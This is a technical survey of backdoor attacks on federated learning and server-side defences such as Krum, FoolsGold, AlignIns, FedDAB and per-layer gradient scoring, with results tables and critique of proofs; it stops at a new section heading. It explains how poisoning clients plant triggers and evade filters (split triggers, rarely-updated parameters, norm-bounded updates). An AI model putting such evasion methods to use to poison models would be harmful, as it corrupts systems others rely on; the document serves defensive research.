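# Per-layer gradient checks and client clustering as defences against backdoors in federated learning

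## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, because what people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages.

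The server receives model updates from clients but never sees the data behind them, so a client can train on anything it likes. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Many defences compare the clients' updates, either whole or one layer at a time, and look for outliers.

### One round of federated averaging

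The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. The server draws a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. Client i splits its data into small batches, works out for each batch how to change the parameters so that the error falls, and takes a small step in that direction. After one or more passes over its data it returns its own version of the parameters, θ_i. The server averages the versions it receives, and the average is the global model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of training examples n_i, out of n in total:

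θ_new = Σ (n_i / n) θ_i

McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of pairs of digit-recognition networks. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values and trained on different small samples, it had a lower error than either network. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same global model, as in the second case. This shared starting point also makes the clients' parameters comparable one by one.

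What a defence compares is the update, the difference between what a client sends back and what it received:

Δ_i = θ_i − θ

A neural network is a stack of layers, and Δ_i^ℓ stands for the part of the update that belongs to layer ℓ. If K clients take part and all count equally, the averaging step becomes

θ_new = θ + (1/K)(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K)

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks and defences, weights all clients' updates equally because an attacker could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

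An attacker can still have too much influence when all clients have equal weight. In a round of ten clients, each moves the global model by a tenth of its update, so an attacker can compensate by multiplying its update by ten. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced this method as model replacement, and *BaFFLe* (2020) describes it as potentially devastating even when a single client uses it in a single round. An update ten times the usual size is easy to notice, so attackers who want to stay hidden send updates of ordinary size over many rounds.

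### A red square that means "automobile"

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) defines a backdoor as an exploit that an attacker embeds in a model during training and that a trigger in the input later activates. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical example with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The trigger is a red square of 3×3 pixels in the lower right corner. Each malicious client pastes the square onto 30% of its pictures, changes the label of those pictures to "automobile" whatever they show, and trains on the mixture. Its copy of the model learns to classify ordinary pictures correctly but to label any picture with the red square "automobile". Averaging the clients' models carries both behaviours into the global model.

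With four malicious clients among twenty and no defence, the final model classified 90.25% of clean test pictures correctly and labelled 99.77% of pictures with a red square as automobiles. A model trained by the same number of clients without an attack reached 89.20% on clean pictures. A one-point difference between training runs means little, but the backdoored model scored no worse than the clean one, so accuracy on clean pictures is useless for detecting the attack. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* notes that ordinary metrics measure how well a model has learned its main task, not what else it has learned. The tester does not know the trigger, so the test set contains no pictures with red squares.

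Abacha and colleagues test defences against three attacks, which differ in how the malicious clients divide the work and where they put the backdoor.

In the centralised attack, each malicious client trains on the complete trigger, as in the example above. One such client can start to introduce the shortcut into the global model, and several together strengthen it.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. No single update contains the whole pattern, but the server combines the pieces when it averages the updates. *DBA*, the paper that proposed the attack, reports that it succeeds more often and is harder to detect than a centralised backdoor.

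The Neurotoxin attack hides the backdoor in parameters that change little during normal training, where later updates from honest clients are less likely to overwrite it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) report that this can double the time a backdoor survives after the attacker leaves.

The reported success of DBA and Neurotoxin depends on how the malicious clients take part. Dao and colleagues drew malicious clients at random each round, instead of having them all appear together, and kept the number of trigger pixels constant. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, DBA's split trigger worked 37.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger. They also found that Neurotoxin's effect depends on whether the malicious clients share one dataset, since clients with different data pick different parameters to hide the backdoor in. In experiments by Abacha and colleagues, DBA's success rate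 on CIFAR-10 was only 46.42% without any defence. A low success rate for DBA may therefore be due less to the defence than it seems.

### Scoring a defence

Four numbers describe how well a defence does:

- Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the global model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. Some papers call it backdoor accuracy.
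- True-positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags.
- False-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the defence flags by mistake.

A defence can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. If four of twenty clients are malicious and a defence excludes all four along with five honest ones, its true-positive rate is 100% and the backdoor probably fails. But its false-positive rate is 5/16, or 31%, and the model loses five honest clients' data for that round. If those five were the only ones with many pictures of ships, the model gets worse at recognising ships.

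Papers also compute their metrics differently. Abacha and colleagues report the proportion of benign clients flagged in runs under attack, whereas Dao and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for false alarms in rounds where no malicious client takes part. They also average the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, because a backdoor, like any other task, takes time to train.

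### Why honest clients look different from one another

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, which makes false positives more likely. In the IID (independent and identically distributed) case, the training examples are distributed among clients at random, so each client's error matches the error on the whole dataset on average. In the non-IID case this match fails, and McMahan and colleagues allow that a client's local error can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the global error. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, since one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everyone's photographs.

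Researchers usually simulate differences between clients' data with a single number, the Dirichlet parameter α. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws each client's class shares q from a Dirichlet distribution, q ~ Dir(αp), where p holds the class shares of the whole population. As α grows very large, each client's mix of classes approaches the population's, and as α approaches zero, each client holds pictures of only one class. Abacha and colleagues set α to 0.5. Dao and colleagues list papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and note that the ways of simulating the split also vary.

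An honest client whose training data contains only images of ships will send an unusual update, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* concluded in 2018 that honest models vary enough to make anomaly detection ineffective. Later defences are in effect attempts to show that it can work.

### Comparing directions, and trusting the majority

Most comparisons between updates start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

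cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) = ⟨Δ_i, Δ_j⟩ / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_j‖)

The numerator multiplies the two updates entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their similarity is 1. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and have similarity 0, while updates that point in opposite directions have similarity −1. Many defences use the cosine distance, 1 − cos, which is larger when the updates are less alike. The formula also applies to one layer's share of the update, Δ_i^ℓ, which is attractive if backdoors concentrate in a few layers.

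Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update. Abacha and colleagues choose it because the size of honest updates varies a lot when clients hold different amounts of data. However, multiplying an update by ten leaves its cosine similarities unchanged, so a defence that relies on direction needs a separate limit on size.

If the updates fall into two groups, the server cannot tell from similarity alone which group is malicious. The usual solution is to assume that most clients are honest. Abacha and colleagues assume that fewer than N/2 of the N clients are malicious, and their defence trusts the largest group of similar updates.

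An honest majority is necessary for that kind of defence, but it is not enough. On CIFAR-10, the defence kept the attack success rate below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious. The rate rose to 15.32% with 40% malicious clients and 74.94% with 45%, even though most clients were still honest. Main-task accuracy stayed at 84–85% as the defence failed, so monitoring accuracy would again not have revealed the problem.

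Random sampling makes defence harder, because a defence that compares the clients in one round needs a majority of them to be honest. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about one round out of seven.

### When the server cannot read the updates

All these comparisons require the server to read every client's update. In plain federated learning it can, because clients send their updates in clear text (*DisAgg*, 2026). But updates reveal private data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in the vocabulary. The entry for a word is non-zero only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user has typed. They observe that the server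 doesn't need to read individual updates, because it can compute the average from their sum.

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' values. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Let clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 11 and 7, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 100. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 45, and B and C on 80. A sends 5 + 30 + 45 = 80. B sends 11 − 30 + 80 = 61. C sends 7 − 45 − 80 = −118, which wraps around to 82. The server receives three numbers that look random, 80, 61 and 82, and adds them to get 223, which wraps around to 23, the correct sum.

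A real update needs such a mask on every entry, and when phones lose their connection, some masks in the sum would be left uncancelled. In the full protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the remaining clients help the server remove those masks, and the protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, it uses 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates unmasked.

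The masks that protect honest clients' privacy also hide the attacker's update. A server that knows only the total of 23 cannot compute the angle between A and B, and scoring layers separately does not help, because the masks cover every layer. Goldblum and colleagues call it impossible to screen incoming models under secure aggregation. *BaFFLe* works within this limit by testing the global model for signs of a backdoor instead of inspecting individual updates. Defences that compare clients need to see those updates, and the benchmark by Dao and colleagues explicitly assumes a trustworthy server with full visibility into unencoded updates. Clients who join such a system give up the privacy that masking provides, unless cryptography lets the server compare updates without seeing them.

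Several defences try to detect backdoors without showing the server individual updates. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts clients into random subgroups that change every time and lets the server see only each subgroup's combined model. This preserves individual privacy, but the server can't examine a malicious client's update separately. *FLAME* (2021), which clusters updates by cosine distance, has a private version in which two servers jointly compute the distances and clusters without either seeing an update. It filtered poisoned models about as well as the non-private version, but took up to three orders of magnitude longer to run. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) also uses two servers, which compute the length of each update and its cosine similarity to a reference.

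Filtering updates privately has since become faster. In *PRoVeFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) encrypt the updates and multiply them by a secret random factor common to all clients. This leaves cosines and rankings unchanged, so the servers can decrypt the masked intermediate results and sort and filter them as ordinary numbers, which is much faster than doing so under encryption. The system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier designs that also spread trust over several servers. Updates stay private unless all the servers collude, so an operator must set up several servers of which at least one is honest. Existing secure aggregation protocols compute sums, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes it as unclear whether they can work at all with rules that are not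 sums, such as the median.

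## Comparing whole updates: overall direction and the signs of parameters

The oldest defences give each client a single score based on how far its update lies from the others, or how closely their directions match. The best-known examples, Krum and FoolsGold, rest on opposite assumptions. Krum treats an update as more trustworthy if it lies close to many others, while FoolsGold treats an update as suspicious if it is too similar to another client's.

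### Krum, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied Byzantine clients, which may send the server anything. They proved that a server cannot tolerate even one such client if it combines updates linearly, as averaging does. An attacker who knows the other updates can choose its own to make the average any vector it likes.

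Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. The server has to assume a maximum number m of malicious clients. In the slightly adapted version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), each score is the sum of the squared distances to the n − m nearest updates, counting the update itself, where n is the total number of updates. For example, take four one-parameter updates, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with m = 1. The update 2 scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the updates 1 and 3 score 5 each, and the update 10 scores 0 + 49 + 64 = 113, so Krum keeps the update 2.

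Keeping only one update wastes the work of the other clients, so Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the original version requires the number of malicious clients, m, to be below (n − 2)/2, where n is the total number of clients. With 20 clients, it therefore tolerates at most eight malicious ones.

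A year after Krum, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against an attacker who runs many fake clients, known as sybils. Sybils all train towards the same goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differ. FoolsGold computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients and gives a low weight to any client that closely resembles another. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes a further "pardoning" step in FoolsGold, which reduces false positives, and a rescaling step, which sets the highest score to 1 on the assumption that at least one client is honest. FoolsGold needs no upper limit on the number of attackers, but the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of clients.

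FoolsGold need not compare whole updates. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, describe it as comparing only the clients' last layers. It still gives each client one weight, and a backdoor in an earlier layer would not affect that weight.

### How one score can hide a backdoor

The cosine similarity of two whole updates is a weighted sum of the cosine similarities of their layers. Let u and v be two updates, with parts u_ℓ and v_ℓ in layer ℓ. The numerator ⟨u, v⟩ is a sum over all parameters, so the server can add it up layer by layer. Multiplying and dividing each layer's part by ‖u_ℓ‖ ‖v_ℓ‖ gives

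cos(u, v) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ cos(u_ℓ, v_ℓ), where w_ℓ = ‖u_ℓ‖ ‖v_ℓ‖ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A layer's weight is the product of its fractions of the two updates' lengths. If a layer has a fifth of the length of each update, its weight is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The weights add up to 1 when length is divided among the layers in the same proportions in both updates, and to less than 1 otherwise.

Suppose two honest clients have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in every layer, and the weights add up to 1. Their overall similarity is 0.8. Now replace one of them with a malicious client that differs only in the layer with weight 0.04, where its cosine similarity to the honest client is −0.5. The other layers have a total weight of 0.96 and stay at 0.8:

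0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × (−0.5) = 0.768 − 0.020 = 0.748

In that layer the two updates are 120 degrees apart, but the overall similarity falls by only 0.052, a change of less than five degrees in the angle between the whole updates. Even if the malicious client reversed the layer completely, giving it a similarity of −1, the overall similarity would be 0.728. An honest client with unusual data could easily differ from the others by that much, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attacker would also exclude honest clients.

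Krum's distances have the same weakness, because the squared distance between two updates is the sum of the squared distances between their layers. A large difference in a small layer adds little to this sum compared with ordinary differences in the large layers.

A server can examine updates in more detail by scoring each layer separately or by looking at individual parameters across the whole update. AlignIns, which Xu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, takes the second approach.

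### AlignIns step by step

AlignIns gives each client two scores, one for the overall direction of its update and one for the signs of its largest parameters. It removes clients whose scores are unusual and limits the length of the remaining updates.

The direction score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the current global model:

ω_i = ⟨Δ_i, θ⟩ / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖θ‖)

The direction score compares an update with the model's parameters θ, not with the other clients' updates or the model's latest change. A positive score means that the update mostly enlarges the existing parameters, and a negative score means that it mostly shrinks them. Because malicious clients train on the main task and the backdoor at the same time, Xu and colleagues expect their direction scores to be similar to each other and different from those of honest clients. Updates get shorter as training converges,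 which weakens tests based on length, but the direction score does not shrink with them.

The sign score starts with a vote. For each parameter, the server counts how many clients want to increase it and how many want to decrease it, and records the majority sign, p. It then takes the k parameters that a client changed most, by default the largest 30% of its update, and computes the share of them whose sign agrees with the majority:

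ρ_i = 1 − (number of the client's k largest entries whose sign differs from p) / k

Here is an example with ten parameters, so that k = 3:

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority sign | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| Client's update | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The client's three largest changes are in parameters 1, 4 and 7. Their signs match the majority's on 1 and 7 but not on 4, so the client's sign score is 2/3, or 0.67. If all ten parameters counted, the client would score 0.8, because its signs differ from the majority's only on 4 and 6. Using only the large changes gives the disagreement on parameter 4 more weight. Earlier defences that used signs, such as SignGuard, counted all parameters equally, including the many that barely change.

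AlignIns then looks for outliers. For each of the two scores it computes how far a client lies from the median, measured in standard deviations:

λ_i = (x_i − median) / σ

If five clients have sign scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.40, the median is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.094. The last client is 2.3 standard deviations below the median, and the others are within half a standard deviation of it. By default, the defence keeps a client only if both of its scores are within 1.0 standard deviation of the median. Too much agreement with the majority therefore also counts as suspicious. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who copies the majority sign everywhere, which gives a sign score of 1.0 and makes the attacker an outlier. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.82%. When each malicious client instead copied the signs of a random honest client, the rate was 2.34%. Main-task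 accuracy in both runs was about 88%, the level that AlignIns reaches on IID data, so Xu and colleagues probably did not test these attacks in the harder non-IID case.

One standard deviation is a strict limit. If honest clients' scores followed a bell curve and the two scores were independent, each test would remove about 32% of honest clients, and the two together about 53%. Malicious outliers increase the standard deviation, so the tests remove fewer honest clients when outliers are present. Xu and colleagues report accuracy and attack success but not the false-positive rate, so the actual share of honest clients removed is unknown.

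Since neither score responds to the length of an update, AlignIns finishes with clipping. It takes the median length c of the remaining updates, shortens every longer update to c, and averages the results:

Δ = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} Δ_i · min(1, c/‖Δ_i‖)

S is the set of clients that passed the filter. If three updates remain, with lengths 1, 2 and 3, the limit is 2 and the server shortens the longest update to that length. Clipping after the filter helps because honest clients are then more likely to set the limit.

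### How AlignIns performed

Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The malicious clients poisoned half their data with a plus-shaped trigger. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column gives main-task accuracy without an attack. "Perfect filter" is a hypothetical defence that removes exactly the malicious clients.

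| Defence | Centralised attack | DBA | Neurotoxin | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.33% | 71.64% | 76.63% | 85.05% |
| Multi-Krum | 95.57% | 53.81% | 1.22% | 70.89% |
| FoolsGold | 83.27% | 63.56% | 1.49% | 85.97% |
| AlignIns | 1.70% | 1.10% | 2.08% | 83.77% |
| Perfect filter | 1.78% | 1.78% | 1.78% | 85.05% |

The perfect filter's 1.78% is the lowest achievable rate, because even a clean model mistakes a few pictures for the attacker's class. AlignIns does about as well as the perfect filter.

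Multi-Krum did worse against the centralised attack than no defence. A likely reason is that it selects updates that are close to one another, and with non-IID data the malicious updates may be closer together than the honest ones. Removing honest clients then raises the malicious share of the average. Multi-Krum also lowered main-task accuracy by 14 points when there was no attack, which suggests that it discards useful honest updates. FoolsGold worked only against Neurotoxin. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Neurotoxin forcing all malicious clients to use the same set of parameters, which makes their updates resemble one another, as FoolsGold assumes.

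AlignIns also limited backdoor attacks in a larger system with 100 clients, of which the server drew 20 per round. On non-IID data, the centralised attack succeeded 1.90% of the time, compared with 99.99% under FoolsGold. F3BA, an attack that optimises its trigger, succeeded 5.22% of the time with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AlignIns kept attack success to at most 1.20%, but main-task accuracy on non-IID data without an attack was 59.18%, compared with 63.33% for plain averaging. These are the developers' own results, and other groups have since re-tested the method.

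### How much the direction checks contribute

Xu and colleagues also ran AlignIns with parts of it switched off, under the centralised attack:

| Version | Attack success, IID data | Attack success, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.61% | 86.33% |
| Signs alone | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Direction alone | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Signs and direction | 2.04% | 47.04% |
| Signs, direction and clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% |

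On IID data, either check alone is enough and clipping adds nothing. On non-IID data, the sign check alone does worse than no defence, and the two direction-based checks together still let the backdoor through 47.04% of the time. Adding clipping lowers this to 1.70%.

The experiment has no version with clipping alone, so it cannot establish that clipping provides most of the protection. In the closest test, Xu and colleagues kept the clipping but loosened both limits from 1.0 to 2.0 standard deviations, and attack success rose to 57.47%. Since a strict filter without clipping also fails, AlignIns needs both. Its low attack success rates on non-IID data are therefore not evidence that direction and signs alone can identify malicious clients.

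It is unclear why clipping matters so much here, since the malicious clients in this attack only poison their data and do not multiply their updates. Xu and colleagues suggest that clipping evens out the lengths of honest updates and improves detection. But they point out that clipping before the filter would not change which clients the filter removes, because shortening an update changes neither its direction nor its signs. Clipping can therefore affect detection only indirectly, through the model that clients receive in later rounds. Another possible explanation is that learning two tasks at once produces longer updates, so a malicious client that passes the filter has more influence unless its update is clipped.

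The filter is also sensitive to its settings. The PGD attack keeps each malicious model within a fixed distance of the global model so that its update does not look too long. With both of the filter's limits at 1.0, PGD succeeded 2.31% of the time on non-IID CIFAR-10. Tightening only the direction limit to 0.5 raised attack success to 63.60%, probably because the stricter test removed too many honest clients. The share of parameters used in the sign check also matters, but not in a consistent direction. Without clipping, attack success was 47.04% when the check used the largest 30% of parameters, 77.93% with 50% and 61.83% with 70%. Xu and colleagues read this as support for concentrating on important parameters, but if unimportant parameters were the problem, 70% should have been worse than 50%. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, attack success stayed below 1% at every setting of the limits they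 tried.

### A bound on the distance from the honest average

Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The ideal result of a round is the average of the honest updates, and the theorem limits the expected squared distance between that average and what AlignIns produces. For m malicious clients among n, the distance is at most

κ = (1 + m/(n − 2m)) · ((2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c²)

Here ν measures the noise from training on small batches, ζ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ, and c is the clipping limit. Treating everything in the second bracket as constant gives the short form O(1 + m/(n − 2m)).

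The guarantee has several conditions:

- The number of malicious clients m must be below n/(3 + ε) for some positive number ε, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious.
- The noise ν and the differences ζ must be finite.
- The clients' learning rate must be at most 1/(2τ), where τ is the number of local training steps.
- The filter must keep at least n − 2m clients.

With n = 20 and m = 4, the first factor is 1 + 4/12 = 1.33, the filter must keep at least 12 clients, and ε must be below 2. With six malicious clients the factor rises to 1.75, and with seven the theorem no longer applies. The default limits may not keep the 12 clients required when m = 4. If each test removed 32% of clients, only about nine of the 20 would remain.

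The short form makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. For n = 20 and m = 4, the clipping term alone is 1.33 × 8c², or about 10.7c². But clipping limits the combined update to length c. If the honest average is also no longer than c, the two are at most 2c apart, so their squared distance is at most 4c² whatever the filter does. An earlier line of the proof has a smaller clipping term, about 2.7c², but the terms for noise and differences among honest updates are added to it.

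The proof relies only on clipping and the number of clients the filter keeps, not on the direction or sign scores. A server that picked 12 of the 20 clients at random and clipped their updates would have the same guarantee, so the theorem isn't evidence that the two checks find attackers.

Even a much tighter bound would not rule out a backdoor. Squared distance adds up changes over all parameters, regardless of what those parameters do. In the example with cosine similarities, the malicious layer held only 4% of the update's squared length, so replacing it would barely change the total. A small change in the right parameters can matter more for a backdoor than a large change elsewhere, and an attacker can repeat the small change every round. Krum illustrates the gap between such guarantees and actual protection. *Fixing by Mixing* proves a robustness coefficient of 6(1 + m/(n − 2m)) for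 its version of Krum. This coefficient depends on n and m in the same way as the bound above, although the paper defines it somewhat differently. Yet the centralised attack still succeeded 95.57% of the time against Multi-Krum, a close relative of Krum.

A second theorem bounds how far the final model can end up, over the whole training run, from one trained only by honest clients. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the squared server learning rates. If the server's rate stayed at its starting value of 1 for all 150 rounds, the bound would contain a factor of at least 2^150, too large to be useful. A rate that shrinks quickly enough keeps the factor constant.

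### FedDAB: making honest clients more alike

Both AlignIns checks worked on IID data and failed on non-IID data. One way to address this is to make honest updates more similar before comparing them. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) does this with FedDAB, which changes how clients train and then applies checks much like those of AlignIns.

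The change in training concerns how the network represents an input internally. FedDAB treats the network as an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that list into a label. For each training picture, the client computes three such lists: z_g from the global model, z_old from its own model of the previous round, and z from the model it is currently training. It then adds a penalty to its usual training error:

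−log[ exp(cos(z_g, z)) / (exp(cos(z_g, z)) + exp(cos(z_old, z))) ] − log[ exp(d(z_old, z)) / (exp(d(z_g, z)) + exp(d(z_old, z))) ]

The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in two lists. The penalty is small when the current representation is close to the global model's, in direction and in distance, and far from the client's old one. If the current representation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the global model's and 0.5 with the old one, the first half of the penalty is 0.51. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.91. The penalty pulls all honest clients towards the same global model, so their updates should differ less. On CIFAR-100 without an attack, Zhang and colleagues found that the first half of the penalty reduced differences in direction and the second half reduced differences in length. Malicious clients can ignore the penalty, which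 should make their updates stand out more.

On the server, FedDAB replaces AlignIns's direction score with a client's average cosine similarity to all the other clients' updates. The sign score again covers the largest 30% of each update by magnitude, but the server also keeps each client's sign vectors from the last three rounds and adds them to the client's current signs before taking the overall sign. It does the same for the majority sign. The server excludes clients more than one standard deviation from the median on either score and clips the remaining updates to their median length.

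The memory, as Zhang and colleagues define it, has a flaw. Suppose a client's three stored signs for a parameter are all positive. If the client sends a negative sign in the current round, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so the server stores a positive sign for the next round. The stored sign can then never change, whatever the client sends. A client that behaves honestly for a few rounds and then attacks would keep its old signs on such parameters. The memory also took 5.9 GB for 100 clients, and it requires the server to recognise each client from round to round, whereas AlignIns works with anonymous updates.

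The memory seems to matter little. Averaged over three image datasets, attack success under Neurotoxin was 2.67% without it and 2.70% with it. Under PGD, the rate fell from 2.94% to 2.33% when the memory was added.

The training penalty has a clearer effect when the checks are weak. With six of 20 clients malicious on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues averaged attack success over four attacks and two Dirichlet parameters, 1.0 and 0.5:

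| Server checks | Without the training penalty | With the training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direction alone | 15.21% | 9.18% |
| Direction and signs of all parameters | 4.14% | 1.52% |
| Direction and signs of the largest 50% | 1.21% | 0.84% |

Nearly all of the penalty's benefit comes when the data is more unequal. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, the direction check alone kept attack success below 3%. At 0.5, the more unequal setting, attack success was between 21% and 33% with the direction check alone, and adding the penalty reduced it to between 12% and 22%. When the server also checks the signs of large parameters, the penalty lowers attack success by less than half a percentage point. All of these versions include clipping, so the experiment does not show how much FedDAB, like AlignIns, depends on it.

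The complete system did well on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.8 to 0.3, it kept the attack success rate between 3.69% and 4.83%, averaged over four attacks and with 30% to 50% of clients malicious. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and 40% of clients malicious, the centralised attack succeeded 5.84% of the time. The theoretical guarantee is the same as for AlignIns and holds only when up to a third of clients are malicious, so it doesn't cover most of these results.

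Zhang and colleagues also tested malicious majorities. Averaged over the datasets, attack success under PGD was 3.89% with 50% malicious clients, 4.90% with 60% and 14.11% with 70%. These rates are surprisingly low for a defence that compares every client with the median, because a malicious majority should pull the median towards itself. The explanation that honest clients cluster tightly makes sense at 50% but is less convincing at 60%. The results for Neurotoxin are similar but harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as confining malicious updates to the largest 75% of the global model's parameters, whereas the original attack targets parameters that honest training rarely changes.

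A test on text gives a less favourable picture. On Sentiment140, a collection of short messages that express positive or negative feelings, Zhang and colleagues used an inserted sentence as the trigger:

| Malicious share | FoolsGold | AlignIns | FedDAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40.45% | 42.97% | 39.72% |
| 40% | 41.06% | 48.35% | 40.03% |
| 50% | 44.25% | 76.10% | 45.39% |

Attack success rates around 40% can occur even when the backdoor does not work, because the model often confuses the two classes anyway. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues on the same dataset, the rate was 41.57% even with a perfect filter. FedDAB's advantage over AlignIns is therefore close to meaningless at a malicious share of 30%, but it is real at 50%. FoolsGold, which is eight years older and does not change client training, did about as well as FedDAB at every malicious share.

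## Scoring each layer separately

A per-layer check scores each layer of an update separately, so larger layers no longer mask a change in a small one. In the earlier numerical example, a malicious client's overall cosine similarity to an honest one fell only from 0.8 to 0.748, but the similarity for the altered layer alone was −0.5.

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Split each client's update Δ_i into its layers, Δ_i^1, Δ_i^2 and so on.
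2. Score each layer, for example by its distance from the other clients' versions of the same layer or by its cosine similarity to them.
3. Compare each score with the other clients' scores for that layer. Scores from different layers are not directly comparable, because layers differ in size and in how much honest training changes them.
4. Combine the layer results into one decision to keep or exclude the client.

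### Combining the layer scores

Each extra test is another chance to flag an honest client by mistake. Suppose a model has 20 layers and the test at each layer wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. If the layers' errors are independent, an honest client passes all 20 tests with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, and fails at least one with probability

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

In a round with 16 honest clients, a server that excludes every client with a flagged layer would wrongly exclude about three of them. To bring the false-positive rate per client back to 1%, the server would need a rate of about 0.05% at each layer. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the limit would have to rise from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations above the mean.

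This rule judges a client by its worst layer. The server could instead average the layer scores, or hold a vote and exclude a client when at least half of its layers exceed a limit. The best choice depends on how many layers the attacker's changes affect. The table below gives the calculated share of malicious clients that each rule catches when the server tunes it to flag 1% of honest clients. The calculation assumes that layer scores are independent and that honest clients' scores follow a normal distribution.

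| Rule | One layer is 6 standard deviations too high | All 20 layers are 1 standard deviation too high |
|---|---|---|
| Worst layer | 99.7% | 20% |
| Average | 16% | 98% |
| Vote of at least half the layers | 2% | 90% |

Averaging divides the single deviation of 6 by 20 but reduces random variation only by √20, or about 4.5, so the deviation shifts the average by 1.3 of its standard deviations. In a vote, the deviating layer counts as one out of 20, however large its deviation. The worst-layer rule detects it easily but misses most attackers whose deviations are small in every layer.

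Real layer scores are not independent, because an honest client with unusual data is likely to look unusual in many layers at once. The worst-layer rule therefore flags fewer honest clients than the 18% calculated for independent layers. If all 20 tests erred together, the false-positive rate would be 1%, the same as for a single layer. But correlation hurts voting and averaging, which rely on errors in different layers cancelling out. The vote in the table uses a low limit that an honest score exceeds 24% of the time, so with fully correlated layers it would flag 24% of honest clients instead of 1%. A server therefore has to set its limits using scores from real honest updates.

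Some later designs still use voting. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) describes a server that groups suspicious clients separately at every layer, gives each client a pass or fail at that layer, and computes the fraction of layers the client passed.

### Federated Layer Detection

The three designs below are early work from 2022 and 2023. Their developers tested them mostly on small image classifiers, against attackers who did not design their updates to evade the layer scoring.

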